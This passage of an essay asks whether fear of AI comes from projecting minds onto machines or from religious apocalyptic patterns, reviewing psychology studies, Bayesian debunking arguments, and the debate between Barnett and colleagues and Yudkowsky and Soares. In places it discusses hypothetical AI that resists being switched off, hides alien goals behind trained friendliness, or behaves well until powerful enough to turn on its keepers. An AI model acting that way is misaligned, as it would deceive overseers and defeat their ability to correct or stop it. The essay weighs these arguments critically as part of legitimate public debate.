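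None of the factors is meant to explain fear. Loneliness, if anything, should make people fond of a chatbot. The wish for control comes closest to Hume's account, since people worry about things they can neither understand nor predict, and are also tempted to credit them with intentions. In that case the worry and the anthropomorphism would occur together without either causing the other.

The knowledge factor is a problem for critics who attribute the fear to anthropomorphism. If ignorance of how machines work leads people to see minds in them, experts should see fewer minds and be less afraid, yet some of the loudest warnings come from people who build AI. *Lemoine Syndrome* replies that Nobel-winning inventors of AI are as prone to projection as anyone else. That could be true, and the wish for control may still lead developers to see minds in their models, since they cannot fully predict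 what the models will do. But the post offers no evidence, and critics who attribute laypeople's fear to ignorance need another explanation for the fear among experts.

### Gods and robots on the same scales

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked in 2007 what kind of mind people see in different things. Some 2,000 people took part online, comparing 13 characters that included a baby, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, the MIT robot that so affected Brooks. They judged which of two characters was more capable of, say, feeling pain or making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency covers capacities such as self-control, memory, planning and telling right from wrong. Agency here is what people perceive in others, and it is broader than steering towards an outcome. People rated God as having a great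 deal of agency and very little experience, and the robot as having some agency and hardly any experience.

So people saw both God and the robot as minds that plan but don't feel, although they thought God had a far greater ability to plan. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people generally see some mind in AI systems, and more agency than experience. The amounts can be small. In one study it describes, people rated each of several machines, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas, as having more agency than a human fetus but less than a frog. It is hard to see how ratings this low could lead to a fear of machines conquering the world, although people may expect future machines to have much more agency than a Roomba.

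In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) tested whether people think of AI and gods in similar ways. They started from Geraci's observation that people both fear intelligent machines and find them alluring. In their first study, 76 psychology students at a French university, 63 of them women, answered an online questionnaire about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions came from a scale designed to measure attitudes towards God. Six were positive, such as whether participants could trust the entity to protect and care for them, and four were negative, such as whether they could see it as bad.

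The students thought about AI and robots in almost the same way. Their attitudes to both were also related to their attitudes to gods, more closely when the attitudes were negative (B = .61) than when they were positive (B = .17). B is the slope of the line relating the two ratings, so a B of .61 means that for each extra point of negativity about one, students were about 0.6 points more negative about the other. Attitudes to humans were unrelated to attitudes to the artificial and divine group (B = .01), which is evidence against the explanation that some students simply rate everything harshly.

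It doesn't rule out another explanation. A student who doesn't believe in God and has never been angry with a computer might mark both at the bottom of the scale, and enough students like that would produce a correlation even if the two ideas weren't alike. The choice of scale is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the result in an argument about fear, because the negative questions measured anger and disappointment. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity isn't necessarily disappointed in it.

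The second study tested for an association without asking people to report it. Its 49 participants saw strings of letters on a screen and pressed a key to say whether each was a real French word. Twelve were religious words such as "sanctuary", twelve were neutral words such as "silhouette", and 24 were not words. Before each string, a prime appeared for a quarter of a second. It either named divine, artificial or natural entities or served as a neutral control. People recognise a word faster when they have just thought of something related, so if they connect AI with gods, they should recognise religious words faster after an artificial prime.

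| Prime | Neutral words (ms) | Religious words (ms) | Advantage for religious words (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine entities | 662 | 603 | 59 |
| Artificial entities | 652 | 593 | 59 |
| Natural entities | 653 | 645 | 8 |
| Control | 662 | 660 | 2 |

The artificial prime worked as well as the divine one, which is surprising, since one might expect gods to remind people of a sanctuary more than robots do. But the study had only 49 participants, and its statistics contain errors. For the key test of whether the prime affected the two kinds of words differently, Spatola and Urbanska report F(3, 46) = 5.12 with p = .044, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .004. The text and the table also give different effect sizes for the same comparison. The incorrect p makes the result look weaker, so it may be a misprint, and both values are below the usual .05 threshold. Even so, the result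 is too uncertain to rely on heavily until someone replicates it.

The authors also offer a rival explanation. People may sort things into "like me" and "not like me", and group gods with machines because neither is human or natural. On that view, the students have no special idea of a divine machine, and they feel the same mixture of fear and allure that anyone would feel about a powerful stranger. For the questionnaire, this seems at least as plausible as the main hypothesis. It fits the word task less well, since being unlike a human doesn't obviously remind people of a sanctuary.

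Students who described themselves as keener on new technology were more negative about AI, which counts against the idea that more knowledge means less fear. Spatola and Urbanska suggest that knowing a little about AI can make people more negative than knowing nothing, because popular reporting is alarmist. They also predict that experts would not link AI with gods at all, but they could not test this because every student in the sample knew little about AI.

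### Blessed by the algorithm

People who link AI and religion unprompted often sound pleased. For *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Singler (2020) collected every tweet she could find with that phrase from September 2014 to October 2019. Most of the 181 were about luck, such as a musician's video taking off, a good Spotify suggestion, or a Lyft driver's profitable day. The largest burst of tweets came after a Twitter executive overheard the driver's remark and repeated it. Only 15 tweets fell solely into her category of specific religious elements, and another 11 combined those elements with something else. When she searched for people "cursed by the algorithm", she found seven.

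Singler doesn't claim that the phrase was common, but she argues that even jokes and metaphors can shape what people believe. The tweets show something about where the religious language comes from, because a Lyft driver's income depends on a system that he can neither see into nor argue with, much as a farmer's depends on rain. This is close to the situation in which Hume thought people invented gods. The tweets mostly expressed gratitude, but a search for "blessed" will mostly find happy people, so they are weak evidence of how many others are anxious.

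*Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) gives a darker picture. It coined the term "GPTheology" for the treatment of ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles. The researchers gathered 2,051 texts from six Reddit forums, used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual points, and grouped these into 29 clusters of similar ideas. They found people who expected an AI apocalypse, hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, consulted ChatGPT like an oracle or identified AI with the Antichrist.

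Such talk clearly exists, but the method cannot show how common it is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", then told the model to look for religious content in the results, so they were very likely to find some. Cheres and colleagues say the users' own religious language shows that the researchers did not impose the framing, but they had selected many of the posts for that language. Some of the searches also picked up people who were hardly worshippers, such as those who wrote "I talk to ChatGPT every day". Many users also seem to be joking, like the one who stays polite to the chatbot so that it will spare him when the revolution comes.

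Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported that in experiments, people prompted to think about God were more willing to take recommendations from AI. They favoured the explanation that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, which makes advice from other humans somewhat less appealing. A further study of 53,563 people in 21 countries linked religion with the use of automated financial advisers.

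When Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, they found no effect that they could distinguish from zero. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, FORRT's entry in an atlas of replications, lists four of the correlations as 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the difference might be due to how faithfully participants did the task meant to make them think of God, and to what they already thought of AI. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so the effect could still be real, but for now it is poor evidence that people carry feelings about God over to machines.

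### Does seeing a mind make people afraid?

Iris Berent, the Northeastern University psychologist who wrote the golem article in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how a perceived mind could turn into a threat. She starts from our intuitive expectation that objects move only when something pushes them, while people move because they want something. This is why a ball that starts rolling by itself astonishes us, but a person who gets up from the couch and walks to the fridge does not. Berent holds that we are all intuitive dualists, who feel that mind and matter are separate even if we know that thinking happens in the brain.

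A thinking machine breaks this rule because it is plainly matter yet behaves intelligently. Berent argues that people would rather distort the facts than give up the rule, so they imagine that the golem has a mind and poses a threat.

Each step of Berent's argument is plausible, but the evidence she cites that people in many societies are intuitive dualists supports only the beginning of it. If the whole argument is right, strong dualists should fear AI more than weak ones, and the fear should fade as thinking machines become ordinary. Berent reports no test of either prediction. She also grants that "none of this proves that the 'robot rebellion' is impossible", and her reasons for thinking it improbable come from the machines of 2020 rather than from psychology. Siri, for example, listed branches of McDonald's when someone asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's.

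*Lemoine Syndrome* goes straight from people seeing minds in machines to people fearing them. Its title recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. His case fits only half of this theory, because he saw a mind in the chatbot but wasn't afraid of it and wanted Google to respect its wishes.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing a mind in AI goes with fearing it by measuring both in the same people. In four experiments, 2,702 participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the first, 254 Americans read either that Corion could do nothing on its own or that it acted independently. The independent Corion switched itself on when a breeze cooled the room, dropped its calculations and read about wind. In the second, 256 others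 read either that Corion felt nothing or that it had felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone then rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100 and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that AI in general may be harmful, for instance to future generations.

Describing Corion as autonomous raised ratings of its mind by about 28 points, and describing it as sentient raised them by about 45. Perceived harm rose by only about half a point in each experiment. In the later experiments, Pauketat and colleagues combined the two descriptions in every possible way. Across the paper, sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind. Autonomy did more to make them feel threatened, and the effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent.

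The description that raised the mind ratings most was not the one that frightened participants most, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because they see a mind in it. They seem to have worried more about what a machine could do by itself than about whether it had feelings. Such a machine is quite different from Searle's target, a machine with conscious malice. But it has somewhat more than minimal agency, because the autonomous Corion had inner goals and chose new ones. Seeing a mind also made people kinder. In the autonomy experiment, they agreed more strongly that AI deserves respect and fair treatment, and this effect was larger than the effect on perceived harm.

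The experiments are a limited test of projection because the researchers told participants that Corion was independent, and the participants drew a reasonable conclusion from what they had read. The results do show a real but weak link between seeing a mind in a machine and fearing it. However, the harm questions were broad enough to cover both lost jobs and a machine takeover.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a subtler influence, ordinary wording, makes people see a mind in AI. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube. Half the packets used human terms, for example in the statement that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do".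 The other half described mechanisms instead. Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI, including whether humans might become unable to turn advanced systems off.

The wording made hardly any difference. For the two technologies together, the data favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures, including fear of losing control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive. After reading articles warning of catastrophe from AI, another 97 people had a much worse opinion of its effect on society and less faith in safety testing. But their fear of losing control did not clearly change, so one reading session may be too little to shift it either way.

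Anthropomorphism may still have something to do with fear. Hou and colleagues varied the wording of what participants read, but this may not have changed how much of a mind they saw in AI. Before and after reading, participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read about language models in human terms did not use noticeably more human terms themselves than those who had read about mechanisms. After years of headlines about what AI thinks and wants, a few pages without such verbs may be too little to change how people see it.

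However, the people who had read the warnings of catastrophe did describe the chatbot in more human terms than before. This fits the order Hume proposed, in which people feel alarm first and then imagine an agent behind it, but the support is thin. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but their Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, is 2.67, and elsewhere in the same paper they call a factor of 2.89 weak. They also took the warnings from published articles without editing the language, so the readers may simply have picked up the vocabulary.

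## Does a religious shape or origin count against the fear?

The experiments have found only a weak link between projection and the fear of AI. Even if projection causes much of the fear, the critics would still have to show that this makes the fear less likely to be true. Some of them also cite the fear's resemblance to religious prophecies of the end of the world as evidence against it, an argument that depends on how close the resemblance is.

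### Which features fit extinction

Robert Geraci, the historian of religion who looked for gods in robot films, also made the best-known comparison of AI forecasts with religious ones. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he picked out three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

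*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) details the parallels between ancient apocalyptic texts and the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as the Book of Revelation, evil rules the world and good people suffer until God overthrows it and founds a purified kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil see the human body as the problem, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. They predict that machines will soon become far more intelligent than people, who will then copy their minds into machines and live forever as software. The dead will even be brought back through sufficiently detailed simulation. In this account evolution guarantees the outcome, as God's plan did in the ancient texts. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) also compares the thousand-year reign of Jesus on Earth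 to the belief that technology will create a paradise here before machines replace biological life.

The parallels are close, but Moravec and Kurzweil were looking forward to all this. Moravec was so little worried about hostile machines that he expected "antisocial software" to sell poorly and go out of production. A forecast that AI will kill everyone has much less in common with Revelation:

| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Forecasts of extinction |
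|---|---|---|---|
| A world out of joint | Evil rules and the faithful suffer | Minds are stuck in slow, mortal bodies | Not needed |
| An upheaval | God defeats evil | Machines surpass human intelligence | Machines surpass human intelligence and people lose control |
| A new world | A purified kingdom | A universe turned into a thinking computer | None for people |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds in machines | None |
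| A guarantee | God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress | Usually none, because people could stop building AI |

Only the upheaval clearly fits. Someone who expects extinction need not think the present world is bad, and probably fears losing it because it is good. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a later book, Geraci calls apocalyptic believers "fundamentally optimistic". He says that Hollywood's disaster films are "eschatological" rather than apocalyptic, because they show the end of the old world without the start of a new one. By that standard, a forecast of extinction isn't apocalyptic either.

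Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to fit the fearful forecasts to a pattern of six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. But Thelot's AI version takes the flawed body and the coming utopia from optimists and the threat to survival from pessimists. Most of the pattern does fit some people who hold both views, expecting abundance if a superintelligence has the right goals and extinction if it has the wrong ones. Thelot is wrong, though, to say that the cataclysm is necessary for the paradise in both Revelation and the AI story. In Revelation the faithful pass through the disaster to reach the kingdom, but human extinction would leave nobody to reach the utopia.

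The idea of extinction also has a different history from the idea of apocalypse. Moynihan, in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, argues that people have probably prophesied the end of the world for as long as they have told stories, but that nobody imagined humanity dying out as a species until a few centuries ago. To do so, people had to see themselves as a biological species in a universe that would carry on without them. Moynihan writes that apocalypse gives "a sense of an ending", while extinction is "the ending of sense". But he doesn't address why the idea of extinction grips people, and someone brought up on Revelation may well find a modern forecast of it easier to believe.

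### From the cause of a belief to its truth

The critics' argument, put in premises, runs roughly like this:

1. The fear of AI has a religious shape or a psychological cause.
2. Beliefs with such a shape or cause do not track the truth, because people would hold them whether or not they were true.
3. So the fear of AI deserves little credence.

Thelot comes close to this argument, inferring from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Geraci was more careful in 2010. He wanted people to debate the religious claims in popular science openly because those claims affect what governments fund, and he said this held whether or not the predictions were accurate.

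The premise about shape and cause is partly true, since the fear shares one main feature with the old apocalypses and people do sometimes see minds in machines that have none. It is less clear that either fact explains why researchers are afraid. Of the robotics enthusiasts Geraci surveyed, 30 per cent had read at least one of the apocalyptic AI books. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed such claims before. In any case, those books would have given their readers hope rather than fear.

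The premise about truth is much weaker, because a belief's shape alone tells us almost nothing about whether it is true. Geraci notes that during the Cold War, many American Christians saw a possible world-ending conflict with the Soviet Union as the prelude to God's kingdom. That religious interpretation had no bearing on whether the missiles would work.

A psychological cause can matter more, though it need not make a belief worthless. If people are too quick to see agents, as the theory about rustles in the grass holds, they will raise many false alarms. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is unreliable, but its owner should still check the kitchen because it also goes off in a fire.

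The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief as false merely because of where it came from. The standard counterexample is the ring structure of benzene, which the German chemist August Kekulé said came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about chemistry, but it does not count against the ring, which chemists accept because of later experiments.

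Yet the origin of a belief is sometimes a good reason to give it up. Say a father takes his daughter's temperature, reads 39 degrees and concludes that she has a fever. Then he finds out that the thermometer is stuck at 39. The reading had nothing to do with her temperature, so he should drop his belief unless he has other evidence for it. A debunking argument like this succeeds only if the cause really does explain the belief and would have produced it whether or not it was true, and the believer has no other support for it. But the father should not conclude that his daughter is well. He knows as much as he did before he picked up the thermometer, and if she is flushed and shivering, he still has reason to worry.

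### What the debunking takes away

A made-up example with numbers shows how much a debunking argument about AI could achieve. Suppose that everything a person knows about AI, apart from the fact that many people fear it, makes it 10 per cent likely that the danger is real. Suppose also that a widespread fear is four times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, say 80 per cent against 20 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

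P(danger, given the fear) = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31 per cent.

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. People widely fear 80 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones. So 80 of the 260 feared technologies are dangerous, which is again about 31 per cent.

Now suppose a critic proves that projection would produce the fear whether or not a technology is dangerous. People will then widely fear 80 per cent of the safe technologies as well, which is 720 of them. Of the 800 they fear, 80 are dangerous, so the probability of danger falls back to 10 per cent. It does not fall to zero, because the critic has shown only that the fear is no evidence of danger, and the 10 per cent was never based on the fear. To get below 10 per cent this way, the critic would have to show that people are more likely to fear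 AI if it is safe than if it is dangerous, which would be surprising.

Projection probably has a weaker effect than this. If people widely fear 60 per cent of safe technologies and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, the probability that a widely feared technology is dangerous is about 13 per cent. That is so close to the original 10 per cent that the fear hardly matters as evidence. The critics have a strong case on this point, and nobody should be very worried about AI just because many other people are.

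The same applies to worried experts, for a different reason. An expert's fear is evidence for someone who can't follow the expert's reasoning, but someone who has understood and weighed that reasoning should not count the fear as a further argument.

A successful debunking still leaves the independent arguments, which would have some force even for someone who had never heard of the golem. One is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. Critics may be right that projection makes this premise look more plausible than it is, but they still need to say what is wrong with it. Melanie Mitchell did so with her example of the person sent for coffee, and her objection doesn't depend on whether the fear has a religious origin.

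### Prophets who were wrong

The long record of failed doomsdays is a more serious objection, because it is evidence of how often such predictions come true. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 dates for apocalyptic events, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. According to Geraci and Robinson, Ruth Kline, the last member of an English religious group called the Panacea Society, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return.

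Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, asks why anyone should believe the latest promises when no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil can point to measurable technical progress, which he finds more promising than a vision in the night. His remaining objections are about technology and economics. He argues that exponential growth can't go on for ever and that the step from automatic email replies, which Kurzweil was then working on at Google, to godlike machines is larger than enthusiasts admit. The email example is now out of date, since language models write whole emails and a good deal of computer code, but extrapolating from a curve is still just as risky.

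*Memetic Judo #1*, a post about the charge that defenders of the fear are doomsday prophets, gives their standard reply. If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it. Anyone who looks at the record will therefore find only failed predictions, however dangerous the world has been.

This reply is correct, but it is a weaker defence than it seems. Most of the prophets on such lists predicted the return of Christ or a day of judgement, which people would have been there to see, so their failures count against them as any failed prediction would. The reply would also work equally well for someone who had repeatedly predicted human extinction for thirty years, because it shows only that our survival is weak evidence about the risk and gives no reason to think the risk is high.

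If we take the record at face value, we can estimate the chance that the next prediction will come true with a rule proposed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule adds one to the number of past successes and divides the result by the number of predictions plus two. For 200 predictions and no successes, that gives 1 ÷ 202, or about half a per cent. This is far below 10 per cent, but still alarming when the prediction is that everyone on Earth will die. The estimate is crude because it treats a computer scientist's warning and a sermon as the same kind of prediction.

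It might be fairer to compare the fear of AI with warnings that experts gave. In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo lists four: overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He calls the overpopulation warning false and the other three true, but says that people averted or reduced those three dangers because they heeded the warnings. The sample is tiny, and Petillo admits that he listed the cases from memory. It is also doubtful that the hole in the ozone layer would have wiped out humanity. And a disaster that people prevented can look much like one that was never coming, unless somebody has measured the cause, as scientists did with ozone. Still, the list shows that readers can't predict how a warning will turn out just from the fact that it foretells doom, and need to ask what it is based on.

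### Can the case for doom be tested?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the basis of the warnings. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will acquire goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

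Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's argument "more theology than science" because of its method. They object that the two theorise about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, support the theories with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain their concepts through parables. The chapter with the main argument contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but almost no experiments. This is a better objection than a resemblance to Revelation, because a bad method is a reason to doubt its conclusions.

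A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. According to Barnett and colleagues, no observation of today's AI could falsify the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI's misbehavior as a sign of alien drives, but when an AI is friendly, they answer that its developers repeatedly trained it to sound that way, so its friendliness is very little evidence of what is going on inside.

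That answer uses the same reasoning as the critics' argument about projection. If training would produce friendly talk whatever the AI's goals, then friendly talk is weak evidence about those goals, just as a fear that projection would produce anyway is weak evidence of danger. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. A poisoner would also smile and offer them round, but nobody should believe the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence.

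The cookie example is a good one, but it depends on how much we know about coworkers. Millions of them have brought in cookies, hardly any were poisoners, and nobody had spent months rewarding them for looking generous. So the suspicion is extremely improbable from the start, and a smile doesn't change that. The two sides disagree about how probable the equivalent suspicion of a future superintelligence should be at the start, and the example can't settle that.

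Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but they also say that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. A theory can't be both untestable and in conflict with the evidence. The charitable reading of the criticism is that when the evidence goes against the natural version of their theory, Yudkowsky and Soares retreat to a version that the evidence can't contradict.

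Some of the criticism shows that people can argue about the theory as they would about any other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They therefore expect the results of training to be much more predictable. They may be wrong, but their argument is about how training works, which researchers can study.

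Readers who answered Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguments that do not rest on experiments. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. Another thought alien goals were irrelevant, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that it is easier to predict where a process will end than the steps on the way. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. That is true, but the beginner's confidence comes from the results of many earlier games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligences.

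Much then depends on whether the dangerous stage will arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill us, and that these ideas must then work the first time on AIs strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage, with AIs somewhat like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. If that stage comes, it will supply the missing tests, because people could watch such systems go wrong and correct them. But good behaviour during it would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much. They compare such AIs to dragons that grow slowly, behave well until they are fully grown, and then roast their keepers.

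An untested theory may be true, but it is a poor basis for near certainty. So the charge counts more against a book that says everyone will die than against Jacob Coxon, who resigned over a 10 per cent chance.

### Pascal's wager

Even a small chance might justify a great deal of worry if the stakes are high enough. This idea has a religious precedent. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as though God exists. The believer gains an eternity in heaven if God exists and loses only some earthly pleasures if not. Because the possible gain is infinite, any probability above zero is enough.

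In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow accused people who fear AI of making the same bet. He had just shared a stage in Montreal with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who said several times that it would be wildly irresponsible not to take measures against the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things. Doctorow objected by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his figures, people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a god out of a "word-guessing program". Sam Altman wants another two or three trillion, and Elon Musk wants to take the planets apart to harvest all the sun's light. Doctorow asks why they would stop even if all of that failed.

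The question is a good one for Altman and Musk, but it mostly doesn't apply to Bengio's fear. The people staking trillions hope for superintelligence, while those who fear it would mostly prefer not to spend the money. Bengio is a partial exception, since his project, LawZero, aims to build an open and safe AI as a public good. Still, people who fear AI face a similar question. Someone who wants strict precautions should be able to say what would show that they are unnecessary.

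Whether the fear of AI resembles Pascal's wager depends on the probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, holds that reasoning becomes Pascalian when the chance is something like one in a sextillion and only the size of the prize supports the argument. Such a bet has to allow for equally remote chances of the opposite result. Some other god might punish Christians, and an attempt to save the future might ruin it. But the people in AI safety whom the blogger asked about extinction in the next decade gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The blogger, who is much less worried, offers perhaps 1 per cent, roughly the share of people with red hair.

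One per cent is an ordinary probability, and at that level the argument doesn't depend on an infinite prize. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone amounts to 80 million deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. That doesn't show that any particular precaution is justified, since delaying AI might also lead to deaths, but it makes this the kind of question governments deal with all the time.

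People who work in AI safety are not a random sample, because those who thought the danger negligible would have found other jobs. So a critic may say that the true probability is tiny. That is a fair position, but it needs evidence about AI, and calling the fear a wager provides none. Putting the probability as low as one in a million also requires great confidence. Slate Star Codex, a blog on science and reasoning, asks how many people would repeatedly stake a million dollars against one dollar on their predictions of the course of AI in the next century.

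One commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends part of the charge. Even if the danger to humanity is large, the chance that any one person's career will make the difference may be tiny. That could be a reason not to work on AI safety, or to leave it to governments, but it doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous.

Doctorow ends by proposing that he and Bengio fight corporations first and the "evil god" afterwards, if it ever appears. He says he too is terrified of artificial lifeforms that people made and that have slipped out of control, but he means limited liability corporations, which he also calls "colonizing alien overlords". The image of a monster that escapes its maker is as mythic as anything in Bostrom, and Doctorow applies it to things that certainly exist. His science-fiction language is no reason to think corporations are harmless.

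### Hope and denial have sources too

If a religious shape or origin discredited the fear of AI, it would discredit the hopes for AI even more. All of Geraci's features fit the forecasts of paradise, but only about one fits the forecasts of extinction. According to Geraci, Kurzweil described his own work as a "spiritual quest". National Catholic Reporter reports increasingly religious language in Silicon Valley, both from those who predict destruction and from those who expect people to merge with AI. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that the prophets of doom serve the same interests as the people who think superintelligence will solve all our problems. Critics who use the argument against Yudkowsky therefore have to use it against Kurzweil too, and many do. Thelot and Doctorow, for example, criticize the hopes for AI at least as harshly as the fear.

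Fewer critics apply this reasoning to their own confidence that machines cannot have a will, which has the same kind of sources. One is the belief that God made only humans in his image, and Christian statements on AI in 2025 and 2026 began from that belief. Another is intuitive dualism, which Iris Berent used to explain the fear, but which would also make it seem obvious that mere matter can't want anything.

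Even the dismissal of doomsday prophets may have a religious source. One comment on *Memetic Judo #1* says that it often comes from religious people, perhaps because they assume that nothing really bad can happen unless it is meant to. Another suggests that religious people have met more such prophets. These are only anecdotes, but critics of AI fear could fairly say that much of the evidence against them is anecdotal too.

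Japan's example suggests that a religious upbringing might strongly affect whether people fear machines. Geraci describes Shinto as holding that spiritual power can reside in manufactured things as well as in trees and rocks. When factories first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers gave them flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. Minoru Asada, a robotics professor at Osaka University, says that Japanese people think everything has a soul and see a robot as "a friend or partner".

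Asada was generalising about a whole country, and Geraci admits that the study of robots and religion in Japan needs far more data. But if the description is even roughly right, seeing a spirit in a machine can lead people to welcome it, and whether a robot seems to have one depends partly on where a person grew up. A Japanese critic could then say that Westerners deny machines a will because their religion taught that only humans have souls.

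Citing the religious origins of the view that machines lack agency would be a bad argument against John Searle, whose case rests on consciousness and on what computers do, not on Genesis. The fact that both views have religious origins also doesn't make the fear of AI any better founded. It only means that neither side can dismiss the other because of those origins, so a critic who says that machines have no agency has to say what agency is and why a machine can't have it.

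## What counts as an agent

AI researchers often call a program an "agent" without implying that it has an inner life or can deserve blame, as Facal (2026) points out in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Philosophers who study action usually mean something more. So an engineer who says that an AI system is an agent and a philosopher who denies it may disagree only about what the word means.

At least six definitions of "agent" are in serious use. They are easier to compare when applied to the same examples: a thermostat, a chess program, a bacterium, a chatbot that answers one question without tools, a language-model agent on a long task, and a company.

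### Purpose and feedback

The least demanding definition of an agent came out of the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state of things and a goal.

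*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose by what an object does and how it responds to its surroundings, ignoring what is inside it. An object's behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. The behaviour is under negative feedback if the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, but a clock is not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not heading for any final position.

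They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba simply follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone. They thought the same classification applied to machines and living things, and that no difference in kind between the two had yet been found.

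They conceded that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, but the definition has lasted. Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still defines agency by behaviour alone, as steering outcomes towards a target despite obstacles. A chess program that heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does is an agent in this sense, whether or not it wants to win. This is minimal agency, and anyone who defines agency this way has to accept that some machines have it.

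### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, his term for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. In principle, someone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the electricity through its chips, but nobody could do it in time. It is far easier to treat the program as if it believed certain things about the board and wanted to win. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, it will probably take the queen.

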